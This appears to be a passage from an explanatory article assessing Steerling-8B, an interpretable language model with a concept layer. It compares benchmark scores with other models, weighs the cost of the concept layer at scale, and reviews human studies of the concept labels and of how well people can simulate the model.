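| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
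| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models used between 2 and 16 times as much computation in training, and their data and training methods also differed, so these gaps can't be attributed to interpretability alone. But the comparison doesn't show that interpretability has no effect on performance, and the deficit is large for the instruction-trained version. The models in the table are also far weaker than the best systems of 2026.

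For a closer comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer on the same data. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. This is encouraging, but the smallest models make the trend look better than it is. The concept layer contains about 89 per cent of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone but only 4 per cent in Steerling-8B, so the smallest models have an unusual handicap that shrinks with scale. Nobody has yet trained a model of this kind at the scale of the leading systems.

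The team's study with people tested the concept labels, not whether anyone could predict the model's output. Nine people looked at lists of words associated with 100 concepts and found a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of their judgements, a borderline one in 27 per cent and none in 17 per cent. In a second test with 34 of the concepts, people rated the automatic labels 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other participants. The labels are often sensible, but some of the evidence behind them is weak.

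Predicting the model's behavior from those labels would be much harder. Each token's score can include contributions from 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, so an answer of 100 tokens can involve 16,000 contributions. In the apartment price study, people struggled to simulate a linear model with only eight features. A reader of Steerling-8B's explanations would also have to predict which concepts a new prompt would activate, which depends on the part of the network that remains unexplained.
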